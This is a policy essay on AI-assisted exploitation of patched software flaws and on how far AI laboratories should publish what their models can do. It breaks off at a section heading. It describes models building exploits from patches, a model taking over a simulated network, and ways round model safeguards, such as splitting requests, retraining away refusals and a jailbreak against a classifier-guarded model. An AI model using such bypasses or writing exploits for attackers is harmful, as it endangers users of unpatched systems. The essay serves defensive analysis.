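# Known software vulnerabilities in the age of AI exploitation: how defenders can respond, and whether AI laboratories should publish what their models can do

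## How a known vulnerability gets fixed or exploited

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another person's files or running commands on a machine they don't own. Security specialists call the flaw a zero-day while the software's maker doesn't know about it or has no fix for it yet. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since it became public, and it remains one as long as some systems lack the fix.

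AI has made known vulnerabilities, or N-days, a pressing problem. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model from the AI company Anthropic could turn published fixes into working attacks within hours, while businesses typically take many weeks or months to install such fixes. AI laboratories learn about such capabilities from their own tests, and people in the field disagree about how much the laboratories should publish. Understanding that disagreement requires knowing how a flaw is ordinarily repaired and what attackers do in the meantime.

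### From discovery to installation

Suppose an outside researcher finds a flaw in a widely used program and reports it privately to the vendor or, for open-source software, to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The vendor or maintainers first check whether the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is, a step called triage. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) describes how the company weighed the time a fix would take across every affected product and version, the threat to customers and the likelihood of an attack. Engineers then write a patch, test it and release it. Some vendors release patches on a schedule. Microsoft ships most security patches on the second Tuesday of each month and the most urgent ones separately.

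The flaw also receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures that the MITRE Corporation launched in 1999. Vendors, scanning tools and hospital IT departments can all use the number to refer to the same flaw. Neither the number nor the severity score that often accompanies it shows whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. For evidence of real attacks, defenders use lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), such as those kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the security firm VulnCheck.

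Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in software from Google and other companies, pointed out that a flaw is fixed for the user only once the update is on the device. When a chip maker repairs one of its drivers, the companies that build products on that chip still have to include the repair in their own updates, a delay Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". Even well-run organisations need time to install patches. Xiao and colleagues used Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that automates updates, as an example of fast practice. A patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the enrolled devices, and the forced restart comes on day 11.

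The whole delay is usually called the patch gap. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, measures it from when a fix is released to when the user installs it. Attackers can sometimes see the fix before its release, because open-source projects often publish the changed code before they ship the update. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait between the two was 19 days. It therefore makes more sense to measure the gap separately for each system, from the day attackers can first see the fix to the day that system gets it.

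### What an attacker does with a patch

An attacker who wants to use an N-day can start with the patch. Patch diffing means comparing the software before and after the fix to find the flaw the vendor repaired. If the new version checks the length of an incoming message and the old version did not, the old version probably mishandles overlong messages. Anyone can read the changed lines in open-source software. For closed software such as Windows, the attacker has only the compiled program, which tools can translate back into rough code without its original names and structure, so the work is harder but still possible. Google Project Zero (2019) treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw, even when nobody has marked the change as a security fix. Vendors cannot easily avoid this, because they must send the fix to everyone who runs the software, including attackers.

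After locating the flaw, an attacker needs a proof of concept, which is code that triggers the flaw, for instance by causing a crash. In their tests, Xiao and colleagues accepted a Firefox proof of concept only if it crashed the old version and left the patched one running, which confirmed that it had hit the intended flaw. An exploit goes further and gives the attacker access or control, often after getting past several protective layers in the operating system. The attacker then has to find systems that still lack the fix, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection. Historically, a shortage of skilled people limited exploit writing more than the other steps, which gave defenders time to install their updates.

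A flaw with a fix (an N-day) can do more harm than a flaw without one (a zero-day). Administrators have no patch to install against a zero-day, but someone has to find the flaw without guidance, and each use risks exposing it to the vendor, so its owner has reason to use it sparingly. With an N-day, public information shows attackers where to look, and they have no secret to protect. Xiao and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days for this reason. Whether an N-day does more harm than a zero-day depends entirely on how fast people patch, since an N-day can't harm a machine that already has a working fix. The history of one Windows flaw, which was a zero-day for years and then an N-day for a few weeks, shows the difference.

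### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was a US National Security Agency (NSA) exploit that let an attacker take control of a Windows computer remotely. It used a flaw in Server Message Block, a protocol that Windows computers use to share files over a network. According to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post report, the agency used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. In the early years, the exploit tended to crash the computers it attacked, and operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target.

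The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch, MS17-010, on 14 March 2017. Two days later, the US government's computer emergency team encouraged administrators to apply it, in CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017). On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put a large set of exploitation tools online, as recorded in CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017). EternalBlue was among them. Microsoft replied, correctly, that its March patch already dealt with EternalBlue, but computers without the patch were still vulnerable. The leak also removed the hardest part of an attacker's work. The Daily Herald report explained that turning a flaw into a tool takes time and talent, whereas even a novice can do damage with a finished exploit.

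The outbreak came on 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. Attackers had built WannaCry by combining EternalBlue with self-spreading code and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examined the damage to the National Health Service in England. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Another 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. It would have spread further if a security researcher had not found and activated a "kill switch" that evening.

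NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had issued critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch, but it had no power to make them act, and the Department of Health had no formal means of checking whether they had. NHS Digital had assessed cybersecurity on site at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so old equipment was not the main problem. The National Audit Office added that organisations could have protected even unpatched machines by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly.

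Xiao and colleagues cite the 59 days from patch to outbreak as an example of how slowly attackers used to turn patches into attacks. But WannaCry's makers had no need to diff the patch, because they could download the exploit for free. The figure is better evidence of how many machines can stay unpatched two months after a fix. The 28 days from leak to outbreak are a closer guide to what happens when attackers can get an exploit with almost no effort. An AI model that writes exploits on request could give attackers exploits for many patched vulnerabilities, as the Shadow Brokers did for the one WannaCry used. However, the NSA had spent years making EternalBlue reliable, and a newly written exploit may be much cruder.

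People drew different lessons at the time. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, put part of the responsibility on customers who had not updated, though he granted that updates can be a "formidable practical challenge". He also blamed governments for hoarding vulnerabilities. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, answered that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought that the reporting to Microsoft had worked and that the failure was that no senior official had told the public how serious this particular patch was.

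### Full disclosure, secrecy and the 90-day deadline

Everyone who finds a flaw faces a milder form of the NSA's choice. In 1993 Scott Chasin, frustrated with the official channels, founded Bugtraq, a mailing list that published vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that potential victims should know as much as their attackers, and that secrecy left vendors free to neglect repairs. Critics objected that publishing a flaw before its fix exists gives every attacker a head start. One compromise, a policy written in 2000 by a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy, gave vendors five working days to answer a report, and more time to repair the flaw if they had good reasons.

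Coordinated disclosure is the prevailing compromise: the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes details after a fix or a deadline. According to Google Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. The team therefore began in 2014 with a fixed deadline of 90 days. It later published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, and the controversy led it to add a 14-day grace period for patches already scheduled, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. By July 2025 the team had put 2,131 vulnerabilities under the deadline and had published only 95 of them without a patch available. The deadline did not necessarily cause all the fixes, though the team also observed one vendor responding 40% faster over seven years. The limit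 is seven days for flaws already under attack.

Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws partly by arguing that they were hard to exploit. Its reports usually covered one link in a longer chain of exploits, and anyone skilled enough to complete the chain could probably have managed without the report. AI weakens that argument and also makes someone else more likely to find the same flaw during the 90 days. In November 2026 Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set limits of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027.

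### What a laboratory might publish

Disclosure rules developed around individual flaws. An AI laboratory that tests its models on hacking also has other things to publish, and arguments about "publication" go wrong when they don't distinguish between them.

A capability finding is a result about what a model can do. Xiao and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, without publishing the exploits themselves. Vulnerability details describe a particular flaw, including which program contains it, where it is in the code and what triggers it. The program's maker can use them to repair it and an attacker can use them to break into it, but they become much less dangerous as people install the fix. An attack tool or a capable model is something a person can run. The attack tool EternalBlue worked against a single flaw, while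 a model can write exploits for flaws that nobody has found yet. A laboratory that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot take it back.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, about 50 of them at first, an arrangement known as restricted access. *Project Glasswing* (2026) then reported that the effort had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic published totals and a few examples, postponed most of the details until patches were widely in place, and kept the model from the general public because no company yet had strong enough safeguards against misuse. It published the totals because disclosed vulnerabilities lag behind what models can do, so someone who waits for the details will learn about the capability months late.

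The boundaries are not sharp. A capability finding may describe the test set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and vulnerability details can be disclosed in part. Since July 2025, Project Zero has named the vendor and product within about a week of reporting each vulnerability, without giving technical details; Willis argued that this gives attackers no material help. The distinction still matters in practice. The warning that McNerney missed in 2017 would have resembled a capability finding, because it could have told hospitals how dangerous the flaw was without giving anyone the means to exploit it. The hospitals might not have patched in time anyway, since many had ignored the alerts they did receive or failed to carry them out.

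This leaves two questions, and answering only one would be of limited use. Which of these things should AI laboratories publish, to whom and how soon? And what must the people who write, release and install fixes become able to do if attackers may have a working exploit on the day a patch appears?

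## The case for publishing dangerous capability findings

The main argument for publishing capability findings early is that it gives defenders months to prepare that they would not otherwise have. If one laboratory has a model that can write exploits, other developers will soon have one too, and attackers will learn what such models can do by using them, whether or not anyone has published the findings. Software makers, governments and the organisations that run the software will not pay for preparation until they see evidence that it is needed. A measured result, such as the share of flaws for which a model built an exploit, provides that evidence and adds little to what an attacker can do.

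The case for publishing depends almost entirely on empirical questions: how fast the capability spreads, how attackers learn about it, whether defenders act on warnings, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from a published number. It also needs the moral premise that a company owes other people a warning about a danger it has discovered, but most of the disagreement is about the facts.

### How strong the premises are

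The claim that other developers will catch up has the best support. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for a small set of companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic report of 22 May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues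 (2026) expected models at Mythos Preview's level to be widely available in six to twelve months.

It is less certain that attackers would learn what models can do without an announcement. Anyone with access to a capable model can ask it for an exploit and test the result, so skilled and curious attackers will find out quickly. But many criminals copy methods that others have shown to work, and they might learn from a published result which kind of model is worth paying for.

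Preparation costs money and disrupts work before it brings any visible benefit, so managers and ministers plausibly wait for evidence. Events in Washington in 2026 fit this well. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes an administration that had consistently opposed regulating AI. After Anthropic reported what Mythos Preview could do, the White House briefly explored having the government review the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme, but the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The finding clearly got officials' attention, but it may not get patches installed, since the hospitals that WannaCry hit had received explicit alerts. Governments can also respond in ways that hurt defence. On 12 June the US government blocked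 people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable, which presumably shut out some defenders as well.

A criminal group may learn from a published capability finding that AI exploitation is feasible and roughly what it costs, and may then decide to try it. The case for publishing still holds if defenders gain more than attackers do. In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a general framework for comparing the two gains.

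If Cheng and colleagues were right, defenders who acted on the April announcement had between seven and fourteen months to prepare before such models became widely available. That is long enough to shorten an update cycle or change an annual budget, but probably too short to replace a hospital's ageing equipment. Each day a laboratory delays publication shortens this preparation time by a day, and defenders have none if attackers already have the capability.

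### Who makes the argument

People were calling for preparation well before models could write exploits. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed out that a shortage of labour limited hacking and made it "ripe with opportunities for automation", and urged readers to prepare for the next wave of attacks. There was little to measure at the time, and some popular accounts of AI-assisted attacks relied on circumstantial evidence.

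Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has since measured dangerous abilities in the company's models. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) presented this work as a form of "strategic warning". On Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, the share that Anthropic's best model solved had risen from about 5% to about a third in a year. The team called this an early warning sign, but reported that the models did not yet substantially increase the risk to national security. In a simulated network of about 50 computers, the models could not complete an attack without a special toolkit. The team's tests would allow it to warn when that changed. Anthropic also gave a commercial reason for the work, which was that settling on tests and thresholds in advance helped it develop AI faster.

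The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In its April post on Mythos Preview, excerpted in the link collection skybrian-links, Anthropic predicted that defenders would have the advantage in the long run but that the transition would be "fraught", so people needed to act immediately. Xiao and colleagues concluded from their N-day experiment in June that defenders should try to install patches faster. This message may not reach the people who would have to install the patches. On the team's blog, Anthropic names policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers as its intended readers, but does not mention system administrators.

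The UK's AI Security Institute also publishes its results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over a simulated corporate network built by the institute, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A full takeover takes 32 steps and, by the institute's estimate, about 20 hours of human work. The network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The institute expected other developers to produce similar models and advised organisations to apply security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs. This advice is not new, but the finding adds a reason to follow it sooner.

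### Teaching AI agents to hack

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders should build AI attackers of their own rather than rely on warnings alone. They reason that an attack is worth attempting when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of trying. Tailoring an attack used to take expensive skilled labour, so attackers either chose a few valuable targets or sent the same generic attack to everyone. If an AI agent can carry out a tailored attack for $10 and a success brings in $5,000, the attacker breaks even when one attempt in 500 works. An agent can therefore be profitable without being an expert hacker, and small organisations that were never worth an expert's time become targets.

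Zhuo and colleagues don't think developers can prevent AI-enabled attacks by controlling their models. Filtering hacking material out of the training data leaves the general reasoning and coding skills that attacks depend on. Attackers who have a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Filters that check each request can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Restrictions on access fail once a model leaks or somebody releases a comparable open-weight model.

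The paper makes three proposals:

- Researchers should build benchmarks that cover a whole attack, including steps that existing ones omit, such as chaining several exploits together.
- Developers should train agents specifically to find vulnerabilities in real software. Most hacking agents so far have been general models that follow a workflow designed by experts.
- Organisations should confine these agents to audited cyber ranges, which are isolated replicas of real systems, and use the results to train separate models that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws.

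Only the defensive models would be safe for general release. Developers would test each version of an attacking agent and use its score to decide where it may run and who may use it. The paper therefore argues for building dangerous agents and restricting access to them, although its title sounds like a call for openness.

The paper's argument that restricted models can leak also counts against its own plan, because an agent that developers deliberately train to attack could leak too, and it may be more dangerous than the models it was supposed to prepare defenders for. Zhuo and colleagues concede that ensuring responsible use is "a significant challenge" and suggest strict access controls, which they criticise as fragile a few pages earlier. The defensive models may also be risky, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may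 help attackers find and exploit them. The economic argument is stronger. Some people expect attackers to avoid AI agents because they are unreliable, but Zhuo and colleagues answer that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were profitable even though they were unreliable at first.

### Measurements, benchmarks and tools

One can accept the preparation argument for publishing measurements without accepting it for publishing anything else. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) takes roughly this position. It calls for mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, independent audits and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, but says this need not mean making models like Mythos widely available. Anthropic had already published a 244-page model card describing Mythos's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that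 this was the first model card the company had published without also selling the model.

Cheng and colleagues went further and argued that the field also needs public benchmarks. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd soon built ExploitBench, which uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It divides exploit writing into 16 capabilities that a program can check. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so for any flaw in the standard set-up. With a shared test like this, outsiders can compare laboratories and notice when a second model reaches the same level.

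A public benchmark that checks exploits automatically could, however, also be used to train a better attacking model. Zhuo and colleagues point out that hacking exercises suit reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because an exploit either works or fails. How much a release adds to this risk depends on what is already available. Anthropic released the dataset and testing software for SCONE-bench, which measures how well models steal funds from smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The dataset itself revealed little because its problems came from an existing collection of real attacks.

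Publishing tools is harder to justify than publishing findings. Incalmo, the toolkit from Anthropic's 2025 network tests, let models that had failed on their own replicate an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Because such a tool immediately increases what existing models can do, its publisher cannot claim that it adds little to an attacker's abilities, and would have to show that defenders gain more from it. Safety documents can also help attackers. Anthropic redacted parts of its public safety roadmap partly to avoid telling them too much about its protections.

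### What publication could change

Supporters say the main benefit of publishing is time to prepare, but it can also correct assumptions that people formed when all attackers were human. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of those 14, although it took full control through only one flaw that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Even that one case suggests that the ratings underestimate what an AI model can do.

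Published results also help researchers outside the laboratories decide what to work on. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues wrote that AI agents might not routinely discover zero-days and that agents trained to do so were underexplored. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Even informed academics can apparently fall behind quickly when they have only public evidence. The AI Security Institute used its results to plan harder tests with active monitoring and real-time incident response, because tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

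Lawmakers also need evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Disclosure is supposed to ease the dilemma by supplying evidence before anyone has to write detailed rules.

All this matters only if somebody decides differently as a result. A credible finding could bear on several decisions:

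- **Release schedules.** A software maker may decide to ship security fixes weekly instead of monthly. Mozilla has done so for small Firefox updates, although Xiao and colleagues don't show that a capability finding was the reason.
- **Patch deadlines.** An organisation that allows itself a month to install urgent fixes may be relying on exploits taking that long to write.
- **Budgets.** A hospital might pay for automatic updates, for staff to test them, or for replacing equipment that nobody can patch.
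- **Priorities.** A vendor can revise its exploitability ratings, and its customers can stop postponing flaws that only looked difficult to exploit.
- **Software design.** Developers can move critical components to programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaw, which Xiao and colleagues consider a more durable solution than faster patching.

### Publicity

A laboratory that reports an alarming ability is also advertising its model, so readers have reason to be suspicious. Defenders of the laboratories reply that the ability is real and that other people have checked it. The columnist Thomas Friedman argued in the New York Times that Mythos Preview's hacking ability was "not a publicity stunt", according to a summary by the aggregator ScienceToStartup (2026). According to the same summary, technology companies had privately discussed the implications for US security with Trump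 administration officials. The AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell, found a clear advance in its own tests. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself but gave the results and full transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. The Frontier Red Team also published unflattering results in 2025, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to impress people.

These are good reasons to believe the individual results, but a company could still pick the most striking test or the most convenient moment. Critics also have doubts about what such tests measure. If self-interest distorts what laboratories choose to publish, the natural remedy is to give them less choice, as Schneier on Security proposes.

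### What the law requires

California already requires some disclosure of dangerous capabilities. The strictest rules in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must justify the redactions. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless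 the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

California's definition of catastrophic risk is poorly suited to N-days. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. On a plain reading, this excludes an attack that a criminal carries out personally with an exploit obtained from a model.

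The duty to publish also begins only when a company deploys a model to outside users, which seems to include restricted access for selected partners. A company that discovers a dangerous ability months earlier doesn't have to tell the public. It must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of the model, by default every three months, but these summaries stay confidential.

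New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments the governor signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law, including the duty to publish a transparency report for each new model. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 that also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the rules on its safety framework, which is different from measuring what its models can do. KPMG notes that companies must publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the report.

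Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers the N-day problem more directly, because its list of risks to assess includes models that help people carry out cyberattacks, for instance by generating exploits. Signatories send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office but have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the regulator may learn much more than hospitals or software maintainers do.

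In all these places, developers largely decide which tests to run, where to set the thresholds and how much detail to publish. None of the rules requires a laboratory to release an experiment like the one on N-days, a benchmark or its testing software. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, objects that developers still write most of the disclosures themselves, and wants the law to require more independent evaluators. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, due on 16 November. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress from June would instead override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft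 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

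## The case for withholding or restricting what is released

Even California's disclosure law lets companies redact details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, and advocates of restraint want laboratories to withhold more. An attacker can use a published finding the same day, while a hospital may need months to change how it installs updates. Nobody can take a finding back if publishing it proves to be a mistake.

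### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A working exploit for an unpatched software flaw would also be one. An idea hazard needs no such details, because a capable developer who learns that a fission bomb is possible can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially effective idea that is already public.

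Findings about what AI models can do are mostly what Bostrom calls idea hazards and attention hazards, meaning that the risk comes from suggesting an approach or drawing attention to it. Patch diffing was publicly known before 2026, but a criminal group has many ways to make money and doesn't know in advance which are worth the effort. A report that a model has built exploits from published patches shortens the search. Bostrom adds that as defenders get better at identifying their worst weaknesses, their conclusions become more useful to an adversary.

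Bostrom aimed to catalogue the harms of information without weighing them against its benefits, so his account can't settle whether a laboratory should stay silent. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. A company that announces that its model is too dangerous to release has already given attackers the idea of using such models. The harm probably also shrinks each time the idea is repeated. After the publicity around Mythos Preview in April 2026, criminals would have learned little from another report that models can write exploits.

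### Attack research as training data

Publishing test methods can be more dangerous than publishing scores because the methods, like the Incalmo toolkit, may also work with other models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reported that existing models were becoming better at hacking when used with sophisticated harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Anthropic shared the harness its partners used to find vulnerabilities only with qualifying customers' security teams, on request.

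Patrick Fussell, who runs IBM's adversary simulation team, extends the worry to all published research on attacks. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he describes a culture in which people published the new techniques they discovered and others used them to build tools and detections. Criminals read the same posts, but they still had to set up a lab, fix their mistakes and build skill, which gave defenders time to respond. Now a post, code repository or conference recording can become training data for a model that does much of this work for anyone who asks. Fussell expects the most advanced research to move into invitation-only groups, and notes that some conference speakers already describe techniques without releasing all their code.

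He admits that this would make it harder for newcomers to learn the trade and for security teams to build detections from public research. He considers it a benefit that the gap between professionals and everyone else would widen again. IBM's own security business would gain from that wider gap.

Published attacks plausibly end up in models' training data. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, the company worried that the model might have seen the benchmark's published flaws in training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor. However, withholding new research may not slow models' progress much. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had avoided training its Opus 5 model directly on offensive hacking tasks and attributed the model's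 gains in this area to broader improvements.

A model can also use a published report that it never saw in training. In Teiss' *Agentic AI as a cyber-threat*, Robert McArdle of the security company Trend Micro described how his team asked AI tools to recreate a spying group's toolkit from the team's own published analysis. Freely available models without safeguards made it easy to get round refusals, and the resulting code matched the report fairly closely, though not perfectly. McArdle thought that attackers would still need some expertise to produce working malware from most reports. More technical detail gave better results, so he proposed that researchers test their reports on models before publication and make them "LLM safe", with less code and more about a group's methods and aims. Such reports would be more useful to a manager setting priorities than to an engineer who has to recognise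 the malware on a network.

### Forms of restraint

A laboratory can hold something back in several ways, and each leaves different people in the dark.

| Form | What it protects | Who stays uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Users of vulnerable software, while vendors write fixes or the laboratory builds safeguards | The public, until the delay ends |
| Removing technical detail | Systems that attackers could break into by copying the method | Researchers who want to check the result, and defenders who need the details to detect an attack |
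| Private briefing | Systems run or supplied by those briefed | Everyone else, including most small organisations and many foreign governments |
| Restricted access to the model | Everyone, as long as attackers have no comparable model | Defenders outside the programme, who may know what the model can do but not what it would find in their own systems |
| No disclosure | The secret itself, and anyone whom attackers would have targeted because of it | Everyone, including the makers of the vulnerable software |

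Laboratories usually combine these approaches. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development and release of Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, and told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also told the public about the finding while it held the model back, which gave defenders nearly four weeks' notice of the capability before the model came out on 3 September.

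A laboratory can withhold details and still let readers check some of its claims later. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave technical details only for flaws that already had patches. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that is computed from a text but doesn't reveal it. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April.

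Private briefings favour those who already have a relationship with the laboratory. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises the US government early access to its most capable models and advance copies of its threat reports. Complete silence is harder to defend than private briefings. The NSA's silence about EternalBlue protected nobody once someone had stolen the tool. A laboratory that said nothing about a model's capability would avoid giving attackers a hint, but defenders might first learn of it from attacks.

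### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, is the fullest example of restricted access. Anthropic judged that the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and it worried that other developers might release similar models carelessly. It restricted Mythos Preview so that the makers of important software could find and repair flaws first. In the meantime, it planned to develop safeguards on a less dangerous model, and then release models of this class widely.

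The first recipients were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It published the model card, test results and three examples of flaws the model had found, and promised a public report within 90 days.

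On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This approach favours companies with widely used products over those with the weakest defences.

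A week later Anthropic released the next version in two forms. Trusted partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for dangerous hacking work and pass blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the limit still doesn't reach anything dangerous. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

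The arrangement ran into trouble within three days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, and their report prompted the US government's June ban on foreign users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all users. It then tested weaker models, including some of its own, and found they could identify the same flaws. A new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic does not think any model can be made completely immune to such techniques, known as jailbreaks, and aims to make them narrow or expensive.

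As of December 2026 the same division holds. The public can use Fable 5.2, and vetted users can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model underneath. Since October, access has run through the three tiers that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

- **Defense Access** is open to individuals as well as organisations. It covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.
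- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission. It allows exploit development for up to 75 users, who must work under stricter conditions, including background checks.
- **Specialized Access**, to which the Glasswing members are moving, covers tests on systems such as power grids and payments between banks. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

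### Trusted Access for Cyber

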